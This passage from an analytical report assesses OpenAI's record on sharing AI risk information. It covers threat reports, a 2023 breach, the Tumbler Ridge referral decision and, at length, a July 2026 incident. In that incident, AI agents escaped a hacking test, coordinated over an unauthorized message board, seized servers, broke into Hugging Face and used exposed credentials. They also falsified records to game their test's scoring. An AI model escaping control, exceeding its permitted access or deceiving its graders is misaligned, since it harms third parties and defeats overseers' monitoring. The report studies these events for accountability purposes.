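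In June 2026 President Trump ordered a more formal process, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony over concerns about a similar policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA would decide. They could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

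The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence, so OpenAI may still decline. It also sets the threshold by hacking ability alone, so a model that is dangerous in biology could fall outside the framework. OpenAI attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August to review the draft, but the White House had no plans to publish it. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". McGuire wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

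In June, while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, the government used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market. It worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again. OpenAI therefore had good reason to cooperate with officials on GPT-5.6, even if the law didn't require it and whatever the company had promised in 2023. This makes that cooperation weaker evidence of good faith than OpenAI's work with officials in 2025.

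OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that new legislation should strengthen CAISI. This position is consistent with the company's commitment. It would also serve OpenAI's interests, because the company wants the testing to be part of a single national regime, which would be simpler to follow than a different law in each state.

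### The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI made another set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms.

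Internal controls, audits and board oversight would not by themselves give officials information about risks. If an auditor found a serious weakness at OpenAI, officials would learn of it only if the auditor or the company told them.

CAISI, the government body that receives OpenAI's models, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Those concerns matter because a company has less reason to reveal a weakness in an unreleased model if it doubts that technical staff alone will decide what to do with the information.

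## What OpenAI disclosed about misuse and its own incidents

OpenAI has reported regularly on misuse by its users. It has been slower and less complete in disclosing its own failures, although it published more about the worst of them than the law required. Giving a government tester access to a model does little harm to a company's reputation. Admitting that hackers use its product does more harm, and admitting that its own systems attacked someone does more still.

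### The threat reports

On 14 February 2024, almost seven months after the promise, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five government-linked hacking groups, two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. It acted on information it had exchanged with Microsoft. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models for routine work such as translating technical papers, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI wrote that its exchanges with industry partners about such groups reflected "our voluntary commitment" to safe and transparent AI, so it apparently counted these exchanges towards its White House promises.

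OpenAI has published further reports every few months. In May 2024 it described campaigns that try to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them (OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, 2024), and it issued an update that October, a month before the US election. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent surveillance operation and a campaign to produce anti-American articles in Spanish, both seemingly from China. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI October 2025 Threat Intelligence Report Disrupts 40+ Malicious AI Networks* (2025).

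The reports continued in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned over an apparent attempt to influence American debates about AI. In August, OpenAI banned a pro-Russia group linked to a supposed think tank that used real researchers' names, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

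In a mid-2025 operation that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, someone used its models to write malware faster. That gave OpenAI a chance to spot the operation in what looked like its early stages, according to a passage of its report quoted by CISO2CISO. OpenAI banned the accounts. It also credited quick reporting and work with industry partners, who took down the online repository that held the malicious code. The private warning mattered more than the ban because it reached people who could remove the code.

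The reports contain much less information about how common misuse is. OpenAI chooses the cases and generally publishes them after the bans, by which time the operators may have moved elsewhere. It gives no estimate of how much misuse it misses, so a rising number of reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Bans also have limited effect. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a Russian operation that the company exposed in October 2024 was back a year later and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. Because operators may use different models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), its rivals need warnings as much as the public does.

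The early reports were also fairly comfortable for OpenAI to publish. They presented OpenAI as the company that caught hostile states, and it stressed that its models had given those states little help.

Wang and colleagues would not count a public report as sharing with other companies, because their indicator required non-public information. The 2023 commitment has no such requirement. OpenAI's threat reports count towards it because they reach companies and governments and cover trust and safety risks, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement largely leaves out. The private warnings behind the reports count for more, because they can reach someone who can act while an operation is still running.

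### The 2023 intrusion

OpenAI did not publicly disclose a break-in that happened shortly before it committed to sharing information on AI risks. Early in 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Cade Metz of The New York Times reported the break-in in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

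OpenAI's silence that April broke no promise, because it had not yet made the commitment. But its executives mainly considered whether the theft had hurt customers or national security, while the commitment also covers what other companies could learn. A rival could have used a warning to check its own messaging system. OpenAI still did not tell the public after making the commitment, and the public learned of the intrusion from a newspaper a year after the White House announcement.

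### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged signs of possible violent intent. After the shooting, OpenAI confirmed to CP24 and other outlets that staff had considered telling the police and decided against it.

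O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for going to the police. OpenAI also cited users' privacy and the distress that too many referrals could cause, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. An earlier company statement, quoted by The Standard, gave the threshold as a "credible or imminent" plan. A credible plan for an attack months away would meet the earlier threshold but not the one in the letter.

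OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting. Once the killer's name was public, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It told the police about that account too.

Several months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral rules. It would consider a referral even if the user had not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules. She did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old rules. Such a review might have brought this account to police attention before the shooting.

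In the letter, OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of returning users and work with the government on the referral criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for the failure to alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was a serious misjudgement by the company's own later standard, but it is hard to call it a breach of the 2023 commitment. The commitment mentions trust and safety risks, but it reads more like a promise to share knowledge about risks than a duty to report individuals. It also lets OpenAI decide how much engagement with governments is appropriate. OpenAI came closer to what the commitment describes when it explained its referral rules to Canadian ministers, but it did so only after eight people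 had been killed and the ministers had called the company to a meeting.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents running on the models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's later accounts make it possible to reconstruct what the company knew and when it told others.

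| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and trace it to agents in a hacking test, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and reports the flaw they used to its maker, JFrog |
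| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
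| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day, 21 July. The disclosure is weaker evidence of openness than its speed suggests, because by then silence would have been difficult. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, according to OpenAI's technical report.

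The warning signs of May and June are a better test of the commitment because no outsider was asking about them. Agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to communicate and had got around controls on internet access. The commitment covers both, the first as a dangerous capability and the second as a circumvention of safeguards. OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw within a day of finding the damage, which let JFrog start on a fix. OpenAI's accounts don't mention any warning at that stage to other AI developers, whose agents might have been doing the same thing.

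The cause seems to have been poor internal communication more than a decision to hide the problem. The leaders who handled the server incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response, and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. These changes also affect OpenAI's ability to keep its White House commitment, because it cannot warn others about dangers its leaders don't know about.

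OpenAI's public account of the incident improved in stages. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the message board or the warnings in May and June, and it described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. Meanwhile, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026).

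OpenAI was much more candid in its August technical report. It described the missed warnings, the decision to let a test continue, and how agents had gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure, and it gave a day-by-day account of the attack. Much of this reflected badly on the company, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it. The report is the strongest evidence in this episode that OpenAI was willing to share what it had learned, although it came three months after the first warning.

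### What outside investigators could confirm

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said in its first post that they wanted the answers.

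OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and twice invited them back after they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

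The scope was a bigger limitation. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later compromise of its own systems. The scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Their work supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but information about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, still comes largely from the company itself.

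The investigators also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this worry had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms.

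If that is right, OpenAI withheld from a government the kind of information the commitment's heading describes. A company under investigation has ordinary legal reasons to say little, so its response to a subpoena may not show how it behaves at other times. The redacted messages also suggest that OpenAI had told at least some outsiders about incidents. But more than 80 losses of control would be far more than OpenAI had told the public about by the end of August.

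Bonta and OpenAI also differ on how the company discovered the problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. The accounts may be partly compatible, because OpenAI's alarm exposed agents in its own systems, while evidence from Hugging Face helped link them to the attack.

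OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem targeted by the lawsuit and that "every major AI lab" faced it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a weak defence of its record on sharing, because if every major lab has agents that escape its control, each has more to gain from a full account of the others' incidents.

It is unclear how much information OpenAI volunteered to governments in the first days. The technical report names Hugging Face, JFrog and outside experts in its account of the initial response, but no government agency. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta has said his office was "engaged with this incident since the start", but his statement does not establish who contacted whom.

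### What California law requires

Since January 2026 a California law known as SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury
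- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face apparently fell outside all four. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI, a legal research group, agreed that the first three categories did not apply and doubted that the fourth did. Evidence bearing on the fourth came sixteen days after the hearing, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined to try to fool the test's scoring system.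 That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but it is less clear that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's public reports on the attack therefore went beyond what the state believed the law required. In August the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Supporting a stricter law is consistent with its White House commitment, but OpenAI could have given Bonta a fuller list of incidents without one.

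SB 53 requires a second kind of report that might reveal problems earlier. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This matters because the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal use only. But the summaries are confidential and cover catastrophic risks, not every escape from a test.

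The 2023 commitment would lapse if a law covered "substantially the same issues", but SB 53 does not. It does not require companies to share information with each other or to report ordinary jailbreaks, fraud or influence campaigns. Its threshold for reporting incidents is so high that agents could break into another company without triggering a report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Even if a state law could in principle replace OpenAI's promise, the company could not reasonably cite SB 53 as a reason to treat it as expired.
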